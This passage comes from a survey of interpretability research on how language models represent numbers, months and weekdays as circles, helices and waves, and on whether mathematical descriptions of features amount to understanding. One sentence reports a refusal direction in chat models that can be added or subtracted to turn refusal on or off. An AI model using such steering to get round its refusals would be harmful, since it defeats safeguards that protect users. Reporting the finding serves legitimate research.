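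In the early layers, moving the day's representation to a new day's position on the circle shifted the answer towards the new day's answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the new day. It usually worked better than copying the five strongest principal components. The effect faded at layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt. Engels and colleagues also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, and the highest-scoring answer depended on the point's angle.

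They repeated the experiment with the weekday plane they had found earlier using a sparse autoencoder. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's score exceeded the old one's by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for a circle fitted directly to that layer. At layer 6, the two answers scored about the same with the circle fitted at layer 8, but the new answer still led by 2.32 with the autoencoder's plane. The autoencoder's plane is therefore the better candidate for something the model maintains from layer to layer.

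Kantamneni and Tegmark did a similar experiment with their helix, which combines one line and four circles. On a problem like 52 + 25, they replaced GPT-J's activation at the token 52 with the helix's value for 37 and measured how much the model's score for the answer 62 rose. They compared the helix with the real activation for 37, with its first nine principal components, with the circles alone, and with a polynomial that has as many terms as the helix. The table gives the rise at the best layer for six kinds of problem.

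| Problem | Real activation | Helix | Circles alone | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x, if x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

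For addition and subtraction, the helix did better than the first nine principal components, which capture the most variance possible in nine dimensions. When Kantamneni and Tegmark shuffled the numbers before fitting, the helix had no effect, so the formula can't fit just any data. Removing the helix's dimensions hurt addition about as much as removing the whole activation. For three of the other tasks, the principal components did better, so the helix probably leaves out something useful in the activations. Leaving the line out of the helix made little difference in any task, so these results support the waves much more than the helical shape.

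Kantamneni and Tegmark also claim that the models add with the clock algorithm, but the evidence for this is weaker. At the last token of the prompt, waves in a + b described GPT-J's activations well, at some layers better than 27 principal components. But the pizza algorithm also ends with waves in a + b, so finding them doesn't show how the model produced them. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum, but they could not isolate that step.

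In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers, a and b, to the last token. Neurons in roughly layers 14 to 18 build the waves in a + b, and later layers turn those waves into an answer. With only 1% of its neurons working normally and the rest held at their averages, GPT-J still solved 80% of the problems. Replacing the inputs of that 1% with fitted waves kept about 75% of that performance. In Llama 3.1 8B, the waves in a + b had less effect on the answer.

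### Removing waves from the answer scores

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou and colleagues removed waves instead of inserting them. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL to add numbers up to 260, until it was right on 99.7% of unseen problems. Each layer's attention and neurons contribute to the scores of the possible answers, from 0 to 520, and each contribution is a sum of waves over those answers. They removed either the long waves (periods above 10.4) or the short ones, changing the layer's output as little as possible. The table gives the accuracy after each removal.

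| Waves removed | From attention | From neurons | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

With long waves removed from the neurons' output, the model usually got the last digit right but was off by 10, 50 or 100. With short waves removed from attention's output, it was off by less than 6. The neurons therefore mainly supply the approximate size of the answer, and attention mainly supplies its remainders.

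Removing all the short waves would harm almost any model that gives exact answers, because a set of scores that peaks at one answer contains waves of every period. The fall in accuracy alone is therefore not evidence that the model adds with waves. It is more informative that the strongest short waves had periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and that attention and neurons failed in different ways.

Zhou and colleagues also varied the network's starting weights. GPT-2 XL trained on addition from scratch had no spikes at these periods. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its errors were often off by one. GPT-2 small, a much smaller model, reached only 54% from scratch. When they gave it the number embeddings from ordinary pretraining, kept those fixed and started all the other weights at random, it reached 100% in all five runs. The pretrained embeddings help with addition, probably because of the waves,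 but the experiment transferred everything else in the embeddings too.

### Where Llama forms the sum

The experiments on weekdays and months left open whether the model also does the addition on the circle. According to Goodfire's write-up, Llama 3.1 8B answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives the detailed evidence for this account.

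The model's mistakes suggest that it doesn't add months and hours simply by moving around a circle, since on a circle four months after November is no harder than four months after January. It answered every month question correctly when the answer fell no later than December, such as three months after June, but only 55% of those that ran past December. For hours, the figures were 100% and 61%.

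To find where the model combines the two inputs, Feucht and colleagues searched for small subspaces of the residual stream that hold one quantity each. Suppose the model is answering "two months after April", and a second prompt asks about six months after October. If a subspace holds the starting month, copying only that part of the activation from the second prompt should make the model answer December, which is two months after October. In symbols, the activation h becomes

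h + R·Rᵀ(h′ − h)

where h′ is the activation for the second prompt and the columns of R are the directions of the subspace. Training adjusts R until the copying produces the expected answers, while the model's own weights stay fixed. They trained each subspace on 3,584 pairs of prompts and tested it on 512 others.

At the last token, the search worked best around layer 18. The table shows how often copying a subspace just before or just after that layer's neurons gave the expected answer.

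| Quantity copied | Months | Weekdays | Hours | Plain addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value, before the neurons | 93% | 99% | 94% | 62% |
| Amount to add, before the neurons | 98% | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Answer, after the neurons | 85% | 98% | 94% | 97% |

Copying the starting month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often after the neurons of layer 18 than before them, so these neurons seem to combine the two inputs.

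Feucht and colleagues then looked for the circle there, using the same kind of probe as Engels and colleagues. They found a circle at the token for the starting month throughout the model. At the last token, they found no reliable circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the answer was already present at layer 18.

### Moving sums between months and plain arithmetic

If a model uses the same mechanism for months and plain addition, it should be possible to move a sum from one to the other. Feucht and colleagues copied the answer subspaces at layer 18 from "6+8=" into a question about months, expecting the model to answer February. This worked at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, it worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without intervention.

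The copying also worked in the other direction. Putting an activation from "six months after August" into an addition prompt made the model output 14. Over 60% of the copies from month questions gave the expected sum or that sum plus 100, and none made a month more likely. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but their activations produced different numbers. When the model had answered a month question wrongly, as with 20 months after October, the copied activation still gave the correct sum 63% of the time, so many of the model's mistakes must come from converting the sum to a month.

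The extra 100 is odd, but it fits the wave account. Feucht and colleagues found waves in the sum with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. All of these waves repeat after 100 numbers, so they have the same values at 14 and 114. Calendar sums are small, so the model may never need to represent the hundreds.

Weekdays fit less neatly. Sums copied from weekday questions came out four too high, as if Monday were 5. A later experiment worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. The researchers have no good explanation and do not claim to know how the model numbers the days.

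### Twenty-eight neurons

A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B applies a smooth function similar to ReLU to one weighted sum of its input, multiplies the result by a second weighted sum, and writes the product to the residual stream along a fixed direction. Feucht and colleagues chose 28 neurons, about 0.2% of layer 18, whose output directions overlapped most with the answer subspace for addition. When they applied the same rule to months, weekdays and hours, all but one of the neurons they selected were among these 28.

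Setting the 28 neurons to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the others in the layer to zero lowered it only to 86%. Most of the remaining errors occurred when both numbers were large, so the selection probably missed some neurons with long periods.

The neurons fall into groups by period, and each group writes to the plane for its own period. For "four hours after 18:00", the outputs of the period-5 neurons add up to an arrow pointing to the position of 22 on a circle of five, and other groups do the same on their circles. Two neurons handle parity, and without them the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

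In the calendar tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons use one weighted sum for the starting value and the other for the amount to add. In one such neuron, the first sum responds to hours divisible by 5 and the second to amounts of 1, 6, 11 and so on. The clock algorithm requires multiplying two quantities that depend on different inputs. But in plain addition, both sums of every neuron responded to both numbers, and the study doesn't reduce the neurons to a formula like the one for the clock.

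These results agree with the base-10 waves that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted, and extend them to questions that contain no digits. They contradict the idea that the model adds months by moving round the circle of months, but are consistent with the patching by Engels and colleagues, which showed that models read the starting day or month from a circle at that word's token. Feucht and colleagues studied one model, so Mistral 7B could still add on the circle. They did not examine how their model turns 14 into February.

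### A ring or seven separate states

A circle fitted through seven points, one for each day of the week, is not evidence about the arcs between them. Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral, "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which suggests a continuous ring of time. *Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tests whether the ring is continuous in three models and gives its main results for Llama 3.1 8B.

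Researchers drew a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week. In sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", they moved the day token's activation along the curve in equal steps at layer 2 and measured the effect at the end of the sentence. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days.

They also calculated how strongly a tiny change in any direction at layer 2 would affect layer 28. This sensitivity was lowest at the seven days. On a map covering both sides of the curve, the areas of low sensitivity radiated from the centre like spokes. Earlier work had found that activations from ordinary text tend to lie in areas of low sensitivity, so the researchers take the high sensitivity of the arcs between the days as a sign that ordinary text does not produce those activations.

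Part of the pattern comes from the model's vocabulary, which has a separate word for each day of the week. When Gupta and colleagues excluded the scores for those words, the pattern weakened but did not disappear. They also caution that nobody knows whether low sensitivity is a reliable sign of an ordinary activation.

A second experiment tested whether the arcs represent the time of day. If the ring represented continuous time, each day would take up 51 degrees, and times near midnight would lie almost 26 degrees from the day's centre. In prompts such as "It was 9 pm on Monday", the clock time moved the point by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", moved it about as far as clock times did. Almost all (99.8%) of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the ring.

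To see whether the small shift mattered, the researchers used prompts that end just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the day's activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Pushing it the same distance in a direction outside the ring, the one that separates late times from early ones, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

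The arcs do not seem to represent uncertainty either. For prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations stayed near the spoke of one of the two days. When the prompt favoured neither day, the activations lay 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when it named one day with certainty. If position on the ring represented uncertainty, these activations would have been halfway along the arc.

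In excerpts from web pages, activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart. Most of the scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. Gupta and colleagues measured this by ending each excerpt with each of the seven days in turn and subtracting the average activation of the seven versions. This reduced the scatter to 0.23 and left seven clusters.

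The cosine and sine formula therefore describes the order of the days correctly, but a value such as d = 1.5 does not appear to represent anything in the model. This corrects how people read the circle, but it may not apply to other shapes. Weekdays are discrete, and the researchers leave continuous quantities, such as colour, to future work.

### Does the shape belong to the concept?

Intervening on a shape can change the model's answer even if researchers are wrong about which quantity the shape represents. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the last digit of the answer is 1 because 3 × 7 = 21. A probe trained to find the last digit may therefore find a shape that represents the product 21 instead. Kumar and colleagues test for this with a four-stage Bayesian procedure.

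1. **Is the concept readable?** They average the activations for each value of a concept and check whether the averages differ more than they would by chance.
2. **Which shape fits?** For each candidate shape, they calculate how probable the activations are, averaged over the ways the shape could be scaled, turned or flattened. A flexible shape spreads its probability over many patterns, so it wins only if the data need the flexibility. The winner must beat a smooth curve without waves by a factor of about 150.
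3. **Does the concept own the shape?** They remove the directions of related concepts, which they listed in advance, and compare the shapes again.
4. **Does the answer depend on the shape?** They set the shape's directions to their average, or swap in another problem's values, and compare the effect with that of random directions.

They applied this to two-digit addition and multiplication in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, always at the equals sign. Each case is one combination of model, task, layer, concept and way of preparing the activations. The concepts include the two numbers, their digits, the carries and the answer. With unaltered activations, 89% of cases passed the first stage. But most pairs of concepts shared directions, so a successful probe is weak evidence of which concept the model represents.

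Of the 1,457 cases in which they fitted shapes, a ribbon fitted best in 1,208 and a torus in 230. A ribbon is a helix whose radius changes with the value v. It combines the terms

v, cos(ωv), sin(ωv), v·cos(ωv), v·sin(ωv)

where ω sets the period. Without the last two terms it is an ordinary helix. The ordinary helix won only twice and the circle four times. In all 338 of the most clear-cut comparisons, the winner was a ribbon or a torus.

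This refines the earlier helix more than it contradicts it. The comparison included a helix with one period, not the full formula with four. Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted that formula mainly at the number's own token, whereas these activations come from the equals sign. By then the activations have begun to shift towards the answer, and Kumar and colleagues suggest this may account for the extra terms.

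In the third stage, 253 of 1,330 shapes (19%) belonged to the concept being tested, and the other 1,077 were inherited from related concepts. The shapes that passed belonged to quantities such as the two numbers, their digits and the column sums. The shapes for carries and digits of the answer were all inherited. However, the rule is strict, because a shape counts as inherited if removing the related concepts reduces its lead over the smooth curve at all, even if it still fits much better than that curve. A high share of inherited shapes is unsurprising, since most of these quantities depend on one another in arithmetic.

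Setting the shape's directions (at most five) to their average lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points. Doing the same to all the directions the probe had found, typically nine, lowered it by 12.6 points, so the shape accounts for about 61% of the effect. The effect varied between models and was smallest in Llama. Owned and inherited shapes influenced the answer about equally often, in 41% and 42% of cases, so ownership does not predict whether a model uses a shape.

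Only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed every stage. Kumar and colleagues call this count conservative because a case has to clear the threshold at each stage, and conditional because the third stage depends on their list of related concepts. They also measured effects only on the answer token, so they would have missed a shape that affects only other outputs. In the 46 cases, the researchers could defend the shape, its name and its use together. The count is not an estimate of how many shapes the models compute with, since the answer changed in about 42% of the 1,330 cases.

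### What interventions can get wrong

An intervention can also create an effect that does not exist in normal operation. Suppose one coordinate of an activation is 1 for December and −1 for June, but nothing later in the model reads it. A second coordinate is always 0 in ordinary text, but the output would change if it were not. A researcher then copies the activation's component along the diagonal between the two coordinates from a December prompt to a June prompt. The June activation changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the output changes because the second coordinate is no longer 0. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the model uses the diagonal to represent the month.

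Kumar and colleagues point out that comparing a result with random directions does not rule out such dormant pathways. The risk is greater when training selects the subspace by its effect on the output, as in the search by Feucht and colleagues. Their other results make a dormant pathway an unlikely explanation for the shared addition mechanism, because it would not explain why a month question produces its own sum in an addition prompt, or why zeroing 28 neurons ruins the model's addition.

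Feucht and colleagues' steering experiment is less convincing. They trained probes for the waves on plain addition and used them to change the sum in calendar questions. For "four months after March", they moved the waves from the positions for 7 to those for 6, which should change the answer from July to June. The answers shifted towards the intended ones, but the researchers had to push the points ten times as far from the centre of each circle as they normally lie. They think this is because the waves may not fully override the rest of the computation. The areas of low sensitivity around weekdays suggest that a model may also ignore small pushes. Either way, activations that extreme do not occur in ordinary use, so the experiment shows that the waves can influence the answer but not how much they normally do.

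The result of steering also depends on the layer. Other researchers had steered Llama 3.1 8B along the weekday curve at layer 28 and seen the output change smoothly, which looked like evidence for a continuous ring. Gupta and colleagues also saw a smooth change at layer 28, but when they steered at layer 2 on the same prompts, the output changed in steps. Near the output, the activation converts almost directly into scores for the seven days, so moving it smoothly changes the scores smoothly, whatever the earlier layers do.

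Removing a shape can mislead in the opposite way. If a model stores the same number in two places, removing one copy may change nothing, even though the model normally uses it. Engels and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the circle and replacing everything else at the day's token with averages. Their test shows that the circle is enough to specify the day, but not that the model needs it. Kumar and colleagues say that showing a shape is necessary would require removing every representation of the concept at once.

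## Features that no short formula describes

Every feature over a finite set of inputs has an exact Fourier description, because the discrete Fourier transform can write any list of numbers as a sum of waves. The description is informative only if a few waves are enough. If it takes as many waves as there are inputs, it just restates the original list in another notation.

### Words and waves for twelve months

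Suppose a feature is 1 for December and 0 for every other month. The words "is December" are enough to describe it, but its Fourier transform has 12 coefficients, one for each k from 0 to 11. All of them have the same size, so leaving out any one adds the same error. With only the constant and the slowest wave, the rebuilt feature is 0.25 for December and 0.23 for November and January.

The feature cos(2π·5m/12), where m runs from 0 for January to 11 for December, completes five cycles a year. It has only two nonzero Fourier coefficients, at k = 5 and its mirror image k = 7. Describing it in words would mean listing its values. From January to July these are 1, −0.87, 0.5, 0, −0.5, 0.87 and −1, and from August to December they run back in reverse order from 0.87 to −0.87.

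| Feature | Shortest description in words | Nonzero Fourier coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in December, otherwise 0 | "Is December" | 12 |
| cos(2π·5m/12) | A list of values | 2 |
| 1 in March, June, September and December, otherwise 0 | "Ends a quarter" | 3 |
| 1 in January, February, April and August, otherwise 0 | A list of four months | 12 |

A feature for December has a short description in words but a long one in waves, and the five-cycle feature has the reverse. The ends of quarters have short descriptions in both, and an arbitrary set of months has long ones in both. For any feature of the 12 months, the number of months where it is nonzero times the number of nonzero Fourier coefficients is at least 12. A feature that singles out one month must therefore use all 12 waves, just as a click in Gabor's theory contains every frequency.

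Waves are only one way to describe a feature mathematically. The equation m = 11 also describes December exactly, and it is shorter than the words. The number of waves a description needs also depends on the order of the inputs. In multiplication modulo 165, the spectra became sparse only after Chen and colleagues sorted the numbers into classes and reordered each class. Some of the rule-like neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found, such as one for results between 150 and 180, are easy to describe in words but would need many waves.

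### What the describable features have in common

The features with well-supported formulas come from tasks or data with a symmetry, an order or a continuous quantity. Modular addition has the same structure after a shift, curves can point in any direction, months follow one another in a cycle, and the number of characters in a line grows steadily. These formulas can be short because one value and a rule for moving to the next give all the others.

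This pattern partly reflects what researchers chose to study, since they often picked tasks and features that were easy to test.

Dog breeds have no natural order. If a model treated all breeds as equally different, their points would be the equally spaced corners of a simplex. This formula is short, but it would be the same for any set of unrelated things, so it captures nothing specific to dogs. Engels and colleagues count such a set as a mixture of separate features.

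Even a good formula covers only part of what a feature does. The formula for the circle of months gives December's position once the month is known, but it doesn't describe how a model recognises that a text about Advent calendars is about December.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Sparse autoencoders never rebuild a layer's activations perfectly. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies the error in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers fitted a linear map to predict the error from the original activation, which splits the error into a linear part and a nonlinear remainder. The map typically explained about half of the error's variance, with a range of 15% to 72% across autoencoders.

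The linear part shrank as the dictionaries grew, so it probably contains features that a larger dictionary would learn. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed nearly constant while the dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude, with about the same number of features active at a time. In other layers it fell somewhat. Larger and smaller autoencoders mostly did poorly on the same tokens.

To test whether the linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ in kind, Engels, Smith and Tegmark trained a new autoencoder on each. The differences were modest. The autoencoders left 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear part and 59% for the nonlinear part, and the nonlinear part's features were harder to label by about 5 percentage points. Adding either part back to the reconstruction restored the model's performance roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the nonlinear error also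 affects performance.

A better method for choosing which features to activate lowered the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. The researchers suggest that some of this nonlinear error may consist of nonlinear transformations of features, which a dictionary of directions could never learn. Such transformations could still have a short formula, as a helix does even though a dictionary of directions represents it awkwardly.

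Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, measured this problem in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained autoencoders of five designs and counted how many dictionary features it took to rebuild known shapes, such as those for weekdays, years and colours. Two or three well-chosen directions would span many of these shapes, but the autoencoders spread each shape over a larger, overlapping set of features. For years, some features followed the last digit, so they were active every ten years, while others followed the decade. Someone labelling one of these features alone would see only part of the curve.

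The size of the reconstruction error does not measure how much of a model lacks a formula, because some of the error may have a formula, and most of the features that autoencoders recover have labels in words but no formula.

### Neurons with several meanings

A neuron can also be hard to describe because it responds to unrelated things. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if two distinct concepts each activate it strongly and changing its activation affects the model's behaviour on both. A full description of such a neuron has to cover all its concepts, so it is long even if each concept is simple.

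A formula may then be long because of the choice of unit, much as December takes a long formula when described in waves but a short one when described as an equation. According to *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), Bricken and colleagues broke a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features that each had one meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that dictionaries can split one concept across several features or merge related concepts into one, and that the largest models may need tens or hundreds of millions of features.

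Levine asks whether autoencoders recover features that the network uses or only a convenient set of coordinates. Classical theorems guarantee that only one dictionary fits the data if just a few features are active at once and they occur in varied enough combinations. But features in real networks tend to occur together, which violates these conditions.

### Features defined by meaning

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory of training is emerging that will predict broad statistics of networks, much as mechanics predicts the behaviour of physical systems. But they write that "semantically-meaningful functions resist mathematical characterization", giving the example of a function that distinguishes dogs from cats using the pixels of an image. They say people invented deep learning because such functions are hard to write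 down.

They expect their theory to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, and they list a theory of natural data and a formal definition of "feature" as open problems.

A feature that no short formula describes can still have a simple representation inside the network. Levine describes research on several chat models in which a single direction in the residual stream predicts whether the model will refuse a request, and adding or subtracting that direction turns refusal on or off. Specifying which requests lead to refusal is harder. Levine points out that this question has no single correct answer, whereas each entry in a group's multiplication table does.

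The claim that meaning is hard to describe mathematically is therefore strongest for the function that turns an input into a feature's strength. It is weaker for the arrangement of features in activation space, where much of the recent search for structure takes place.

### Automatic searches for shapes

In a 2024 search of GPT-2, Engels and colleagues found few interpretable shapes beyond the calendar ones. This may be partly because they scored only two-dimensional views, and other shapes may need more dimensions. Later methods are designed to search more widely.

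Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, turned the choice of shape into a contest. A researcher gives each activation a label, such as a date, and each candidate shape specifies how far apart two labels should be. On a circle, for example, the distance between dates y₁ and y₂, measured as fractions of a year, is

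2·sin(π·min(|y₁ − y₂|, 1 − |y₁ − y₂|))

Dates half a year apart are at a distance of 2, while 31 December and 1 January, which would be the furthest apart on a line, are almost at the same point. The method finds the linear projection of the activations that best matches these distances, then measures the mismatch on held-out data.

Tiblias and colleagues tested seven candidate shapes, including lines, circles and unordered clusters, in over 60,000 fits. This total covers different datasets, models, layers and candidates, so it isn't a count of distinct concepts. The preferred shapes were similar across models and changed with the question in the prompt. Adding noise along a shape's directions harmed the models' answers, while the same noise in random directions had little effect. But rival shapes often had similar scores, so the researchers needed statistical tests to choose between them.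 The method also needs labels, so it can't find a shape for a concept nobody has thought of.

Bhalla and colleagues drop the labels. They record whether each dictionary feature is active (s = 1) or inactive (s = −1) for each input and fit the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ·sᵢ·sⱼ + Σ hᵢ·sᵢ)

The numbers hᵢ account for how often each feature is active overall, and Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly features i and j affect each other's activity. Jᵢⱼ is positive when the two features tend to be active together, as when they jointly span a shape, and negative when they rarely are, as when they cover separate parts of a curve. The method groups features linked by a large J of either sign. Engels and colleagues had instead grouped features by the similarity of their directions, but that did not recover the groups in a test on weekdays, colours and temperature.

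In Llama 3.1 8B, the search recovered shapes for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a shape the researchers had not known about, for the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They say the method can recover shapes but not reliably, because some features respond to several concepts and blur the groups.

Another approach uses dictionary features that can describe curved shapes. An ordinary dictionary feature depends on a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, while a feature in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) is a weighted sum of products of pairs of coordinates. One example is x² + y², which has the same value everywhere on a circle around the origin. Adding two of these features gives another quadratic formula, so researchers can read a shape from the weights. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026)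 reports that shapes with several dimensions are common in language models' activations. It does not test whether the models need these shapes by removing them, and leaves that to future work.

*From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides activation space into regions and gives each region its own few directions of variation, instead of using a single global formula.

Nobody seems to have estimated what share of a language model's features has a known geometric form. As with vision networks, any percentage would depend on the size of the dictionary. Researchers can also find a curved shape without finding its formula or what it represents.

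### Undescribed or indescribable

A feature without a known formula may have a short one in terms no one has tried yet, as the features in modular-addition networks did before anyone took their Fourier transform. Or, like the arbitrary set of four months, it may have no description much shorter than the list of its values.

Most conceivable features are arbitrary. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign yes or no to the numbers from 0 to 999, but fewer than 2⁹⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 900 binary digits. So fewer than one in 2¹⁰⁰ of these features can have such a description, whatever the vocabulary. Networks that generalise probably learn few completely arbitrary features, since these don't help with new inputs, but networks can also memorise.

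Coining a word for an arbitrary feature makes its description look short, but the word's definition then has to list the feature's values. A fair comparison of description lengths has to count the definitions or fix the vocabulary before looking at the feature. This also applies to a dictionary with millions of learned entries.

Failing to find a short formula for a feature doesn't show that none exists. Gregory Chaitin proved that for every consistent formal system, there is some length such that the system can't prove that any particular object's shortest description is longer. Within a narrow vocabulary, though, it is easy to prove that no short formula exists, as with December and waves.

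Several experiments could still provide evidence:

- **Predicting omitted values.** Researchers can fit a description to some of a feature's values and predict the others. Success means that there is a pattern. Failure is harder to interpret, because 11 months of zeros would not lead anyone to predict the 1 in December.
- **Training again.** A feature that appears in networks with different random starts probably reflects the task or data. The comparison should use whole shapes, because two dictionaries can divide the same curve differently. Bilinear autoencoders, for example, found the same subspaces even when their individual features differed.
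- **Changing the vocabulary.** If quadratic features explained much more of the nonlinear error than the same number of ordinary ones, that part of the error would be undescribed, not indescribable.

A network's concepts could also have short descriptions that people can't express in their own terms. Levine cites Wentworth and Lorell's work on "natural latents", which gives conditions under which the concepts of two models that make the same predictions must translate into each other. A translation can still be very long, so even a concept that meets the conditions might have no short description in human terms.

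## Whether an exact description amounts to human understanding

Every trained network already has an exact description in its weights and the arithmetic that uses them. A person could use that description to calculate by hand the output of Nanda and colleagues' transformer for 50 plus 80 modulo 113. The 512 neurons alone would take about 131,000 multiplications, or a day and a half at one per second. The person would find that 17 gets the highest score but still not understand why.

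Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that an exact description is not enough for understanding. Researchers have every weight of a network that classifies images or plays Go, and can inspect any activation, but neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they know feels that they grasp how it works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to a physicist who can measure and move every atom at will but would still have to work out how the atoms together produce the weather. Simon and colleagues add that a map at the full resolution of the world would be as big as the world, and so of little use.

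Lillicrap and Kording think people need a compact description to understand a system, at least so far, and an exact description may not be compact. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a short set of rules for Go. They also think compactness alone isn't enough. Researchers have compressed image classifiers to about 100,000 parameters, and the results are no easier to understand.

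One suggested test of understanding is whether people can write a network directly in code instead of training it, as they could if they had the right language for describing it. Gromov's handwritten solution passes this test for modular addition, and Olah's team passed it for one family of neurons by writing curve detectors by hand.

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that anyone could describe a network with broad abilities in a way people can understand, because most of what such a network learns comes from a complicated world. For example, no rule connects the facts that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children or clowns often hold them. They also doubt that brains have a useful middle level of description, like temperature and pressure for a gas, because brain cells, unlike gas atoms, may each be unique. The neurons in a small modular-addition network are more like gas atoms, since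 those of the same frequency differ mainly in phase and one rule can cover them all.

### Three criteria

Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what understanding requires beyond accuracy. Three of them apply to formulas for features.

Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, describes a fellow student who memorised an entire logic proof to save time in an exam. If he had forgotten one step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers the plan of the proof and some general methods, and can rebuild the rest. On Wilkenfeld's view, one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description. The description's length includes both the general rule and the details the person needs beyond it.

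Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is also short and complete but doesn't obviously help anyone understand the original. Wilkenfeld avoids this problem by counting only compressions that a person could use to rebuild the information.

A short account also requires a regularity to compress. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a network's internal complexity usually falls when it groks, as it replaces memorised examples with something more compact. While a network only memorises, there may be no short account to find.

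The philosopher Henk de Regt ties understanding to what scientists can do with a theory. In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), he calls a theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculations. For example, someone who knows that gas molecules move faster when heated can see that heating a sealed tin will raise the pressure inside. To understand a phenomenon, scientists also need an explanation that is based on such a theory, fits the evidence and does not contradict itself.

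Lawler notes in *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility* that any theory passing de Regt's test is intelligible, but one that fails it may be intelligible in some other way. De Regt also designed his account for physics, so applying it to a description of one feature extends it beyond its intended use.

The third criterion is causal. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. Knowing the mechanism tells people how to change the outcome, while knowing only a regularity may not. *Understanding Physics* (2021) calls knowledge of mechanisms "understanding-how" and considers it particularly deep because it explains what happens by what a thing is made of. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly hold that an explanation of a network should match its activations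 at each layer, not just its outputs.

The table applies the three criteria to the list of weights and to three of the mathematical descriptions.

| Description | Short account that generates the facts | Consequences visible without calculation | Parts and what they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | No | No | Every part, but not how they work together |
| Rotation, for modular addition | Yes | Yes, with school trigonometry | In part |
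| Numerical integration, for the neurons | In part | Yes, with some calculus | Yes |
| Spherical harmonics of degree 3, for stars | Yes, but the fit is loose | Few, without special training | No |

### Rotation

In Nanda and colleagues' network, five frequencies and five strengths explain 95% of the variance in the scores. A shorter account, "it adds modulo 113", predicts every answer, but it does not predict how close the wrong answers' scores come to the correct answer's, or what happens when a researcher removes one of the frequencies. Which account is the better compression depends on what a person wants to know, as Wilkenfeld's definition allows.

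The waves would hardly help someone who wanted every score exactly. The formula's errors are typically 22% as large as the spread of the scores, so storing the errors instead of the scores would save only about two binary digits each. A score that takes 16 digits to store would still need about 14 to correct the formula's prediction. Most of those digits probably describe noise, since the network performed better without them.

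Someone who pictures clock hands can see at once that the order of the two numbers does not matter, that a single slow wave would leave neighbouring answers almost tied, and that removing one of several waves will often leave the answer unchanged. But nobody could see, without adding up the waves, that the runners-up to 17 are 33 and 1.

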